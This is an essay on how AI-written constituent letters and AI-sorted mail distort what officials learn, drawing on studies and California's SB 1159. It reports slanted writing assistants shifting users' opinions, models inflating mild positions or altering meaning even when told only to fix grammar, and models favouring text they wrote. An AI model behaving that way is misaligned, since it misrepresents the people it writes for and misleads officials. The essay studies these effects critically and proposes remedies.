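An example in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) shows how the second outcome can hurt honest writers. A professor writes recommendation letters for students, half of whom are strong. The professor gains 10 if the reader considers a strong letter for a strong student and 6 if the reader considers one for a typical student. Writing a strong letter reduces the professor's payoff by 4.

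To keep strong letters informative, the reader considers only two thirds of them. If the reader considered them all, the professor would write one for every student, because even a typical student's letter would bring a gain of 6 at a cost of 4. When the reader considers two thirds, a strong letter for a typical student brings an expected gain of 6 × 2/3 = 4, which equals its cost. A strong letter for a strong student brings an expected gain, after subtracting the cost, of 10 × 2/3 − 4, or about 2.7.

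Then AI cuts the cost to 1. Exaggerating becomes more tempting, and to remove the temptation the reader can consider no more than one strong letter in six. The professor's gain from writing for a strong student falls to 10 × 1/6 − 1, or about 0.7. Strong students are hired less often, and the professor is worse off than without AI. A promise not to use AI would help, but the reader has no way to check it.

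The professor example fits campaigns better than constituents, because most people who write have no equivalent of the typical student to exaggerate about. But an office that can't tell a constituent's letter from a campaign's will discount both equally, so the nurse will get less attention even though her letter hasn't changed.

Discounting too much is also a mistake. In the earlier calculation, a representative who ignored a flood of letters that was hard to produce would stay at 40 percent when the evidence justified 87. Relying on trust, as Cluverius expects legislators to do, avoids some errors of this kind, because staff know that a long-standing local group won't invent its members. But it favours people and organisations the office already knows. Someone who contacts a politician for the first time, only because a chatbot made it possible, has no record with the office. So the main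 benefit of easier writing, that new people get in touch, could be lost when the office decides whose letters to take seriously.

### Do citizens who expect this write less?

Schiff and Schiff warned some participants that mass AI-written mail could lead politicians to doubt whether messages came from real people. Compared with the control group, those participants thought legislators would pay less attention to emails, and that emails would do less to change legislators' opinions or decisions. They still supported using AI for political messages, perhaps because they expected it to improve or saw no better option.

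The survey measured what people believe, and it took place only seven months after ChatGPT appeared. In 2025 Schiff and colleagues described a plan for a larger experiment on how awareness of AI mail affects people's intention to write. Even a clear result would leave some doubt, since people who tell a survey that they intend to write often don't.

Page and Ruebeck (2023), in *Reaching across the aisle*, measured emails that people actually sent, although they were not studying AI. They invited Democrats to email Congress about climate change through a form in an online survey. They told one group that up to ten later participants would see an invitation to join them before deciding whether to email. They told another group that the later participants would learn of the email only after deciding, so the groups differed only in whether a sender's action could influence anyone else.

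People were 3 percentage points (about 6 percent) more likely to email when they could have that influence, so some people do respond to whether their letter will have an effect. But the experiment also suggests that this motive is modest. People who could influence others were 16 points more likely to write than a control group whose emails nobody else would hear about, and most of that increase came from other motives, such as wanting to be seen to act. The influence was on other citizens, not on Congress, so the result is only indirect evidence of what would happen if people stopped expecting officials to listen.

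In theory, AI could raise or lower the total number of letters, because it makes them easier to write but may also make people think they matter less. Suppose a letter used to take two hours and now takes two minutes, a sixtieth of the time. If people also come to think that a letter is a tenth as likely to matter, the expected benefit per minute is still six times what it was, so more people will write. The growth in consumer complaints is consistent with this.

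Someone who still spends two hours on a letter does the same work as before but can expect a tenth of the effect, and the office treats a neighbour's two-minute letter the same way. People who write mainly to persuade have the most reason to give up or switch to the quick version. The nurse might still want to describe the closed clinic and the seventy-mile drive in her own words, but if she expects the office to assume that a chatbot wrote them, the quick version will look good enough.

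## What is lost when one model writes and another reads?

A constituent who accepts a quick draft lets a model write part of the message, and the office that receives it may use another model to sort and summarise it. No published experiment seems to have tested this whole process, from a real constituent's request to a real official's understanding of it. Researchers have tested most of the steps separately, usually with paid participants or with models alone.

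### Daniel's letter

Suppose a city council is considering a plan to stop its buses at ten in the evening and run more of them during the day. Daniel, a hospital nurse who works nights, starts his shift at eleven, and six colleagues on his ward also come by bus. He likes the idea of more daytime buses and is only mildly against the plan. He types two lines into a chatbot and asks for a letter to his councillor. This is one plausible course for his message, with the four things a letter can carry:

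| Step | Text | A real person | Side | Strength | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Two typed lines | Yes | Against one part of the plan | Mild | Shift times, six colleagues |
| Letter | Four paragraphs that "strongly oppose" the plan | Yes | Against the plan | Overstated | Shift times, six colleagues |
| Category | "Buses: opposed" | Yes | Against the plan | Lost | Lost |
| Summary | "Most of the 300 letters oppose the plan, citing safety and cost" | Only in the total | Only in the total | Lost | Lost |
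| Reply | "Thank you for sharing your concerns about public transport" | By name | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Daniel never sees the office's label or summary, and the office never sees what he typed, so neither can compare the two. Before AI, aides in many House offices chose from a menu of topics, which would also have lost the shift times at this point. But here the letter had already changed before it reached the office.

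### Whose opinion goes into the prompt

Daniel knew what he thought before he opened the chatbot, but someone who hasn't made up their mind may end up with an opinion that came partly from the software. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 as they typed, which the researchers had set up to favour one side without telling the participants.

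People with a writing assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it is good for society. An assistant that criticised social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The suggestions also affected participants' answers to a survey afterwards, in which 45 percent of the group with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

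Convenience explains only part of this. People who wrote fastest shifted the most, but those who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences shifted too. On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion. Few noticed the slant, and even among people whose own view the assistant contradicted, only 30 percent thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

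A larger follow-up used more divisive subjects, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the follow-up's two experiments involved more than 2,500 people. Those who saw biased suggestions, including those who accepted none, ended up almost half a point closer to the model's side on a five-point scale, and a disclaimer did not prevent this.

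In both studies the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the results show how much a slanted assistant can influence people, not how much ordinary chatbots do. But ordinary models also have slants. *IssueBench* (2025) tested them with about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help on 212 political issues and found biases that different models shared.

If Daniel had sincerely changed his mind while writing, his letter would still have accurately shown what he now thought. But a popular model could nudge thousands of people the same way in the same week, and an official adding up their letters would count them as thousands of separate judgments. Those people may also have thought less about the subject than people who write unaided. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that writing with an assistant can lead people to take mental shortcuts and miss the learning that writing usually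 brings.

### From two lines to a letter

People can know what they think and still send a letter that misrepresents their views. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults about political statements. For each one, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. The researchers gave one of these three responses to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote its own paragraph, and then asked the participant to edit that paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

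People edited the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and they preferred it to their own 63 percent of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry when they used AI. They also seemed richer and better educated.

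The raters found the AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative. But in a third of cases the writer had given the model only a number, so a lot of the extra information can't have been about the writer.

The distortion was smaller when people did more of the writing. Across the 20 traits that the raters scored from 0 to 100, it averaged about 10 points when the model received only a number or a list of reasons, and 5 to 6 points when it reworked a full paragraph. Daniel's two lines are closer to a list of reasons than to a full paragraph.

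AI also made the writers seem more alike. People whose own paragraphs had made them seem unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. A councillor who judges how much people care by how firmly they write would therefore find it harder to tell half-hearted writers from determined ones. Effort would not distinguish them either, because neither group had put in the work of writing.

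These effects were hard to remove. Warning people that AI might make them seem more extreme did not lead them to edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference. Generating several drafts and choosing the one closest to the writer's own position cut the exaggeration by more than half, but people then preferred the AI paragraph only 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. Companies that sell writing assistants therefore have little reason to use this method.

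Asking a model only for corrections may not avoid the problem. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised that year after an expert commented on each first draft. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They measured changes in meaning with software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map.

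The students' revisions shifted their essays a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them much further and mostly in the same direction, whichever model was used. The models changed the meaning even when told to fix only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. A model asked to correct the grammar removed the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce them efficiently.

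In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. People who relied heavily on a chatbot were nearly 70 percent more likely to write an essay that took neither side. Only 27 participants relied on it that heavily, and they did so by choice, so they may have been less sure of their views to begin with.

That result seems to conflict with the finding that AI makes people look more extreme. The most likely reason is that Röttger's models received the writer's position or reasons, while people writing about happiness could adopt a balanced answer from the chatbot. So a chatbot may make constituents who already have a view seem firmer than they are, and make those who ask it what to think seem to have no view at all.

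### From a letter to a label

The closest thing to a test of one model writing and another reading is *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026), in which one copy of a model writes an argument and a second copy infers its position. The researchers tested nine models on 112 debating topics, such as whether to raise the fuel tax. They gave the first copy a position on a five-point scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The second copy saw only the topic and the argument, and chose a position on the same scale. They repeated this 100 times for each starting position on each topic.

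With the standard instructions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Most errors changed the strength of the position rather than the side it took. GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, almost always preserved the two strong positions, but it preserved "agree" only 15 percent of the time and "disagree" 14 percent. By my calculation from the published averages, it turned about four in five mild positions into strong ones. Daniel's mild objection would very likely have reached the office as a strong one.

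Changes of side were much rarer and depended on the model. Among the non-neutral messages, GPT-4.1 reversed fewer than 1 percent, GPT-5.4 about 2 percent, and GPT-3.5, a much older model, more than 22 percent.

To find out whether errors came from the copy of GPT-5.4 that wrote the arguments or the copy that read them, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to read 100 of the arguments on the statement "The use of AI should be abandoned". When the model was told to agree with the statement, most of the readers thought that all 20 of the resulting arguments disagreed with it, so the error was in the writing. When the assigned position was "disagree", the readers recognised it as mild, but the copy that read the arguments mislabelled it as strong.

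This was one of the paper's examples of a badly distorted topic, so it doesn't show how often either error happens. The researchers noticed that models had particular trouble with negatives and with topics involving bans. That is worrying for letters to officials, because many ask a government not to stop something.

Liu's experiment is simpler than a congressional office's mail. The "sender" was a position on a scale, without personal details such as a bus route or a hospital, and nobody checked the letter before it went out. The reader also had to make a finer distinction than an office needs to count supporters and opponents. When judged only on telling support from opposition, the better models did well on most topics.

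### How errors add up

Even a few reversed letters could matter in a close contest, depending on which side they come from. Suppose 60 percent of the people who write support a plan. The writing model accidentally puts 5 percent of each side's letters on the other side, and the reading model then mislabels 5 percent of each side's letters. The first step lowers the share in favour to 59 percent, and the second lowers it to

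0.59 × 0.95 + 0.41 × 0.05 = 58.1 percent

Each step moves the result a tenth of the remaining distance towards an even split. After ten steps, the total would still show about 53.5 percent in favour. Balanced errors make a majority look smaller, but they can't turn it into a minority unless a step gets more than half the letters wrong.

One-sided errors can reverse a majority. If 60 percent of letters are supportive, and 20 percent of those are counted as opposed while no opposing letters are counted as supportive, the total shows 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent in favour. Any error rate above one in six among the supporting letters would reverse this majority.

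GPT-5.4's errors were closer to the one-sided kind. It reversed few messages overall, but it reversed 7.6 percent of those that started as "agree", and these made up more than four fifths of all its reversals. When the researchers told both copies to check their work as an impartial reviewer would, the overall score improved, but the model reversed 25 percent of the messages that started as "agree". At that rate, 60 percent support in the example would look like 45 percent if every supporter were a mild one and the model reversed no opponents. Giving the model more time to reason cut that reversal rate to 1 percent.

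An office could find the reading errors by labelling a sample of letters by hand, but it would miss the writing errors, because staff would compare each label with the letter and not with what the constituent had asked for. If a chatbot had turned Daniel's request into a letter supporting the plan, a careful aide would have labelled it as support.

### From 300 letters to one line

Summaries lose much more than labels do. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news story about library repairs through a chain of 100 copies of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, each instructed to share the important parts of the text it received from the previous one. On average, fewer than nine of the story's 26 trackable details survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

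The name of the city always survived. Half the hedges and half the claims disappeared after a single step, and half the quotations and percentages were gone within about three steps. An office's chain might have only three or four steps, so these early losses matter more than those by the hundredth. For example, if Daniel had written that he would "probably" have to give up nights, the summary could easily leave out the "probably" or the whole claim.

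Telling the model to share only the important parts also encouraged it to leave things out. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly studied repeated translation, found that stricter instructions and less random output reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. An office that told its model to keep every figure and quotation would presumably lose less information.

Another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments is closer to summarising a mailbag. They wrote texts with four competing arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, or about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Arguments that people usually find strong had kept 25 percent of their content by the end of the chain, and weaker ones 14 percent. The two sides of each debate survived about equally well, which helps an official who only wants to know both sides' main arguments.

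Weak arguments did nearly as well as strong ones, or better, when they were passed on alone, and lost out only when they appeared alongside others. A summary of 300 letters puts all the reasons together, so a point about shift times at one hospital would probably lose out to safety and cost, which far more people think of, even though the councillor had presumably heard about those already.

Strong feelings also faded. The researchers passed along posts announcing a new job with varying amounts of emotion. On a seven-point scale, the most emotional post fell from 6.8 to 3.7 and the second most emotional from 5.1 to 1.5. Texts with different degrees of certainty moved towards the same moderate level from above and below.

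A writing assistant may make a mild letter sound firmer, and repeated summarising may make a furious one sound calmer. These changes don't cancel out, because both make constituents' letters more alike. People who read the relayed texts also had little reason to suspect a problem. They rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### When thousands of letters share the same errors

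An official might hope that with enough letters, the mistakes will average out. This works only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose each letter differs from the true average of opinion by some error, and the errors in any two letters have correlation *ρ*. The average of *n* letters is then only as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent letters. For 1,000 letters and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. The first 100 letters are already worth about 17 independent ones, and a million would still be worth only about 20. If 60 percent of writers support a plan, a count based on 20 independent letters will typically miss the true figure by about 11 points, compared with 1.5 points for 1,000.

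Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for letters to officials, and 0.05 is an invented figure, but the correlation is probably above zero when models write the letters. In Röttger's study, no two models pushed readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. Using a different company's model to read the mail may therefore protect an office less than it expects.

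Letters that people write themselves also share errors, since many writers repeat claims from a campaign or a news report. A fair comparison would need the correlation between errors for both kinds of mail. The formula also applies only to averages, so it has little bearing on Daniel's shift times. One letter could establish those, no matter how many others contained the same mistake.

A model can also favor text it wrote, which matters when an office uses one to choose which letters a member should see. The best evidence comes from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and then judge them. Most models preferred their own version to the human one, with a bias of 67 to 82 percent after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring, applicants who used the same model as the employer were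 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for each of 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the letters out of ten. When the scoring model saw only the letter, the highest-scoring writing model raised a candidate's score by about 0.45 points on average, and the lowest-scoring one reduced it by about 0.53. The two lowest-scoring writing models were small ones that people can run free on a laptop. When the scoring model also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst pairing, the choice of writing model pushed about two of 25 strong candidates below weaker ones.

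If letters to officials work the same way, a constituent with a paid chatbot could have a slightly better chance of reaching the member's desk than one with a free model. The smaller effect with a CV suggests that style matters less when the reading model has definite facts about the writer. A letter with no facts leaves the model little besides style to judge.

Real markets with AI on both sides are harder to study. Pagan and colleagues describe Wiles and Horton's *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* as giving AI to both sides of a job market, but the summary on Horton's website mentions AI drafts only for employers. Employers offered the drafts were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing, but their postings were more generic and didn't lead to more hires.

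### What no later step can put back

Some of the lost content sounds easy to restore, since a good model could turn "Buses: opposed" back into four fluent paragraphs. But those paragraphs could not contain Daniel's shift times. Information theory calls the general rule the data processing inequality. If the letter depends on Daniel only through what he typed, then

*I*(Daniel; letter) ≤ *I*(Daniel; prompt)

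where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The same inequality applies to the label, the summary and the reply. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains illustrate it. At the end, the researchers asked the model to rewrite the final text for a human reader, and the average number of surviving details went from 8.7 to 8.8.

A model can still add facts by looking up, for example, how many people use the last bus, and the councillor might find that more useful than anything Daniel knows. It can also make information easier to find, for example by picking out all the letters about hospitals from a pile of 10,000. But if Daniel had typed only that he was against the plan, a moving passage about a nurse waiting alone at a dark bus stop would have been fiction, even if it happened to match his life. A chatbot that remembered his shifts from an earlier conversation could include them, because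 he had supplied them himself.

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, complain that senders use models to inflate a few points into long prose, which recipients then use models to compress. They propose changing the start of this chain by having a model interview the sender and turn the answers into a structured record, which the sender would check and the recipient could query. Boston's Open Feedback tool applies part of this idea by asking residents questions before they submit a comment.

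An interviewer could ask Daniel how he would get to work if the last bus left at ten. He might answer that a colleague could drive him, or that he would have to give up night shifts and lose the extra pay. Either answer would tell the councillor something Daniel's two lines had left out, and would show how much the plan mattered to Daniel more reliably than the word "strongly", which the chatbot chose.

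There is little evidence that this works. Rafi and colleagues built their system for academic papers, and their preliminary tests found gaps in reliability that they think developers must fix before anyone uses it for important messages. The model's questions can also steer people. Daniel would probably give a more alarmed answer if a model asked how the plan would put him in danger than if it asked how he travels to work. If it asked every resident the same leading question, it would introduce the same kind of shared error as a slanted writing assistant.

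## What could keep public input usable?

A useful remedy has to protect at least one of the four things an official can learn from a letter: whether a real person sent it, which side the writer takes, how strongly the writer feels, and what the writer knows. Most ways of checking letters also make them harder or riskier to send.

### California's SB 1159

California's SB 1159 excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the terms "person", "member of the public" and similar terms in the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows no votes against it in either house. Like most California laws signed in 2026, it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

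The new definition changes less than it seems to. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 1159* (2026) that no government agency was treating software as a person, so the definition's effect isn't entirely clear.

The law lets people use AI or agents for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). The nurse could have a chatbot write her whole letter about the clinics, and Daniel could send his councillor four paragraphs made from two typed lines. Someone whose agent commented on every item before every city council in the state would probably fail the test, but the law doesn't set a numerical limit.

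The law is less certain for organisations. Companies and associations still count as persons under most of the amended laws, so a comment that an environmental group drafts with AI is the group's comment. But the protection for AI users covers only natural persons. The public records section also excludes "other nonhuman entities" a few lines after listing corporations as persons, though a court would presumably not read that exclusion literally.

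SB 1159 also bans knowingly using AI to make it appear that a human contacted an agency. This ban targets forgery but has three weaknesses. It names no penalty. It covers only forgery with AI, so a contractor who pasted stolen names under a form letter, as in the 2017 net neutrality campaign, would not break it. A company that bought a list of supposed supporters could also say it didn't know they had never agreed.

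Still, the ban fills a gap, because an existing California law against deceptive bots covers attempts to sell something or influence an election, but not attempts to influence an agency.

### The case for the law and against it

State senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, argued that automated messages drown out real people. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) quotes Cabaldon asking at a hearing how to "find three or four real human beings" among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours. Cities and counties supported the bill because their staff have to process the messages. In a letter quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026), their associations cited the emails against Southern California's gas heater rules and treated it as settled that AI had written them.

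Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, objected that officials would have to decide which comments came from humans without clear criteria. To decide accurately, they would probably have to invade commenters' privacy. California's open meetings law for local government lets people comment under an alias or without giving a name or address. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, feared that an agency could declare someone an AI and ignore their records request. Both groups pointed out that agencies can already push back on records requests that are too broad or burdensome.

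Legislators added the protection for personal AI use and the ban on false representation after these objections. These changes answer the worry that the law would silence people who need AI to take part, such as some people with disabilities, but not Oakland Privacy's question about how officials would know. Almost every automated message arrives under a human name, so an agency must find out whether the named person sent it before applying the new definition.

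The law lets agencies look for AI with the verification tools that large AI companies must offer under an earlier California law. The Assembly committee's staff described that earlier law as covering audio, images and video, so the tools might expose a fake speaker on a video call but are little help with letters. Even a good text detector wouldn't show whether the named sender had agreed to a letter.

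### A federal study of how agencies process comments

The Administrative Conference of the United States, which issued recommendations on mass and falsely attributed comments in 2021, has begun a project on how agencies handle the comments they receive. According to *ACUS Update* (2026), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, the project will examine how agencies receive and analyse comments, develop responses, and use contractors and AI tools.

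The Conference advertised for consultants in April 2026, offering up to $25,000 in fees. It requested public comments on October 26, and a list of related notices in PolicyRisk's *Administrative Conference Adopts Three Recommendations for Better Government* (2025) gives December 28 as the deadline. Its members will not consider the recommendations until December 2027 or June 2028. By then agencies will have used AI to sort comments for years, and the recommendations will not be binding on them.

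The project could be most useful if it persuaded agencies to publish how often their tools mislabel comments. Ascher notes in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that agencies could use AI at many points in making a rule. A commenter who doesn't know where an agency used AI can't tell whether it made a difference.

### Checking who the sender is

Offices and agencies could adopt several remedies without waiting for the Conference or a new law. Each protects different parts of the information in a letter:

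| Remedy | Real person | Side | Strength of feeling | Facts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or address checks | Yes | No | No | No | Deters people who need anonymity |
| Disclosing AI use | No | No | A little | No | Penalises honest writers |
| Contacting a random sample of senders | For the pile as a whole | Yes | Partly | Partly | Staff time, and some people may feel interrogated |
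| Publishing arguments instead of totals | No | No | No | Yes | Hides how many people wrote |
| Surveying random constituents | Yes | Yes | Partly | Rarely | Money |

Congressional offices already check senders' addresses, which stops outsiders who give their real address but not a forger with a list of local names and addresses. A confirmation link sent by email does little better if the forger supplied the email address. A stronger check would use contact details the office got elsewhere, for example by mailing a code to the person's registered address. That would expose most impersonation, but it would add days to a process that now takes minutes.

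Stronger checks also keep some real people away. A factory worker might want to tell the Environmental Protection Agency anonymously that the filters at work are switched off at night, and an immigrant might want to comment on an immigration rule without giving the government an address. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. The ruling doesn't settle whether an agency could require names on comments, but people have similar reasons for staying anonymous in both cases.

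Identity checks can also make the mail less representative. Suppose 1,000 people on each side of an immigration rule would write, and a check puts off 5 percent of the supporters and 40 percent of the opponents. The office would receive 1,550 genuine letters, 950 in favour and 600 against, so an even split would look like 61 percent support.

An office can avoid most of this harm by making verification optional and reading everything. It could count verified constituents separately and treat the rest as a source of facts and arguments, which staff can check without knowing who sent them. The worker's report about the filters would still be useful, because an inspector could visit the factory at night. Cryptographic methods might eventually let people prove that they live in a district without revealing who they are. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño,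 Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) mentions research on combining privacy with verification in digital democracy.

### Asking people whether they used AI

An office would learn very little from a tick box for AI use, though it would be simpler. Someone who used AI to check their grammar would have to tick it, as would someone who sent an AI-written letter without reading it, and a forger would leave it blank.

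An office that discounted ticked letters could easily make things worse. Suppose it receives 1,000 genuine letters, half of them written with AI, and 80 percent of the people who used AI tick the box to say so. It also receives 300 forgeries, none of them ticked. The 400 ticked letters are then all genuine, while a third of the 900 unticked letters are forged, so the office would give less weight to the group with no forgeries. It would also penalise people who needed help with their English, and experiments have found that people trust writers less after learning that they used AI.

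It would be better to ask what the writer wanted to say before using AI. A form could ask for a sentence or two of the writer's own notes, in any language, alongside the finished letter. Daniel's notes would show his shift times and his mild objection, and staff could see that the chatbot had added "strongly". People could generate the notes too, but most constituents would have little reason to. This would preserve facts and strength of feeling better than a tick box, though nobody seems to have tested it with letters to officials.

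Campaigns could disclose more than individuals. If officials knew who had paid for a batch of emails, where the list of names came from and what each person had agreed to, they could judge the batch much better than if they knew only that AI had helped with the wording. But small groups would have more paperwork, and donors to unpopular causes might fear retaliation. A rule that applied only to paid campaigns above a certain size would exempt most volunteers.

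### Writing back to a few of them

The commissioners in Forsyth County, North Carolina, exposed a campaign by replying to a few of the people whose names were on its emails. An office can do this more systematically by choosing senders at random and asking whether they sent the message.

An office needs only a few answers from senders to find out that some messages are forged. If a tenth of them are, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one forgery. Measuring the share of forgeries is harder because many people won't answer. Suppose an office emails 400 senders, 120 reply and 30 of those deny writing. The share of forgeries among the 400 could be anywhere from 7.5 percent, if everyone who didn't reply wrote their message, to 77.5 percent, if none of them did.

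The office would learn more by contacting fewer people and trying harder to reach them. If it chose 50 senders at random and phoned or wrote until 40 had answered, and 10 denied writing, the share of the 50 who would deny it would lie between 20 and 40 percent. Sampling error would add roughly 13 points of uncertainty either way, but the range would still be narrower than with 400 emails. Tracking down 50 people might take an aide two or three days.

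A phone call can also recover information lost between a constituent's prompt and the office's label. An aide who reached Daniel could ask whether he opposed the whole bus plan, how much it mattered to him, and why. If the office's software had wrongly labelled him a strong opponent, the aide would find out.

Some people would find such a call intimidating, especially from an agency with power over their benefits or immigration status. To reduce the pressure, an office could sample both sides in the same way, have someone outside the agency make the calls, and delete the answers after counting them. It should also not treat a refusal as evidence of forgery. The calls have to come before the decision, when finding out that half the opposition was invented could still affect the vote.

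### Publishing arguments instead of totals

A federal agency would often find a list of the distinct arguments in a docket more useful than the number of comments. Marcum and Paine point out that a high total can roughly measure public feeling but can hide the few useful comments. Until September 2026, the totals on regulations.gov were also easy to inflate, as Marcum and Haddad showed.

Such a list could give each argument, the evidence offered for it, links to the comments that made it, and eventually the agency's answer. Commenters could then check the agency's work before the final rule came out. A scientist whose toxicity study was missing could complain while the agency still had time to read it, rather than going to court after the rule was final. This would also limit the harm from a model that tends to skip certain kinds of comment, as long as the people it skipped looked at the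 list.

The list would not show how many people cared about the rule. An official ought to know if 800,000 people write their own comments to oppose a rule, as about that many seem to have done on net neutrality. An agency could instead break the total down into verified individuals, form letters and comments it hasn't checked.

Once arguments matter more than the number of comments, campaigns have a reason to produce more arguments. A model can generate thousands of distinct objections to a rule, some citing invented studies, and an agency must answer any that are significant. If staff needed 20 minutes to assess each of 10,000 such comments, that would take more than 3,300 hours. AI could help them group the objections and check citations, but an agency that relied heavily on it could miss a real argument among the invented ones.

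Changes to regulations.gov also wouldn't reach every agency. Marcum and Paine count more than 200 agencies that use the site and 129 that don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve and the FCC have their own systems, so no reform of regulations.gov would have affected the FCC's net neutrality docket.

### What 400 random people can tell an official

A survey of randomly chosen constituents is the best way to learn how a district divides on a question. If *n* people answer and a share *p* of them support a bill, the usual margin of error is about

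1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 400 answers and an even split, the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.025, or 4.9 percentage points. In 19 surveys out of 20, the result will be within about five points of the true figure. The size of the population hardly matters, so 400 people are enough for a House district of 710,000 or for the 17 million people whose air the Southern California board regulates.

The formula doesn't apply to mail, because people decide for themselves whether to write. If supporters in an evenly split district are twice as likely to write as opponents, about 67 percent of letters will be in favour. That share will vary somewhat with 400 letters and very little with 100,000, but either way it will overstate support by about 17 points. More letters will only make the office more confident in the wrong estimate.

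Surveys have a milder version of the same problem, because people can decline to answer. If 6 percent of supporters respond and 5 percent of opponents do, an evenly split public will appear to be 54.5 percent in favor. Pollsters reduce such errors by weighting answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, but they can't eliminate them. They also have to choose whom to invite, because software could fill in an open online poll as easily as it writes letters. At a response rate of 5 percent, they need to invite 8,000 people to get 400 answers.

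Survey figures seem most likely to affect legislators' votes if they arrive shortly before a vote on the same issue, judging by the New Mexico experiment and the opinion dashboard that few legislators opened.

Surveys can also measure how strongly people feel, though less reliably than which side they take. It is easy to claim to care deeply, but a person picked at random has less reason to exaggerate than a campaign does. The weak point of surveys is that they can miss what only a few people know. If 300 people in the nurse's district relied on the closed clinic, a random sample of 400 residents would have about a 16 percent chance of including even one of them. If the sample had 40 people from rural areas, the margin of error for that group would be about 15 percentage points. The representative could therefore use a survey to learn how the district feels about rural clinics, and the nurse's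 letter to learn what happens when one closes.

A survey also covers only the questions its writers thought to ask. Nobody could survey every district on every bill and proposed rule, and most people surveyed about an obscure rule would be hearing of the subject for the first time. Whoever writes the questions gains some of the influence that campaign organisers have now. Offices could save surveys for decisions that draw heavy or suspicious mail, and publish the exact wording of the questions with the results.

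### Models that stand in for citizens

Some researchers have proposed asking models what citizens think. In augmented democracy, an idea César Hidalgo proposed in 2018, each citizen would have a digital twin, a model that predicts their choices and might even vote on their behalf. Hidalgo sees this as a way to let people influence individual policies without having to study all of them.

Gudiño and colleagues tested whether models could make such predictions. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website compared pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. They made 8,719 choices among 67 policies, about 33 per person. The researchers further trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, along with details such as their age, sex, education, location and political leaning. The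 models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details.

The best model, Llama 2, was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The next three scored between 69 and 70 percent. The models usually did better than a simple rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. They also predicted choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't help, with 65 to 77 percent accuracy.

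In this test, the twins predicted each person's choices from a short description alone, without any record of that person's past choices. Two 26-year-old liberal men in Rio de Janeiro with master's degrees would get the same predictions, however much they disagreed. At 77 percent accuracy, a twin would get two or three of every ten choices wrong on average. If its errors were independent, it would get all ten right only about 7 percent of the time.

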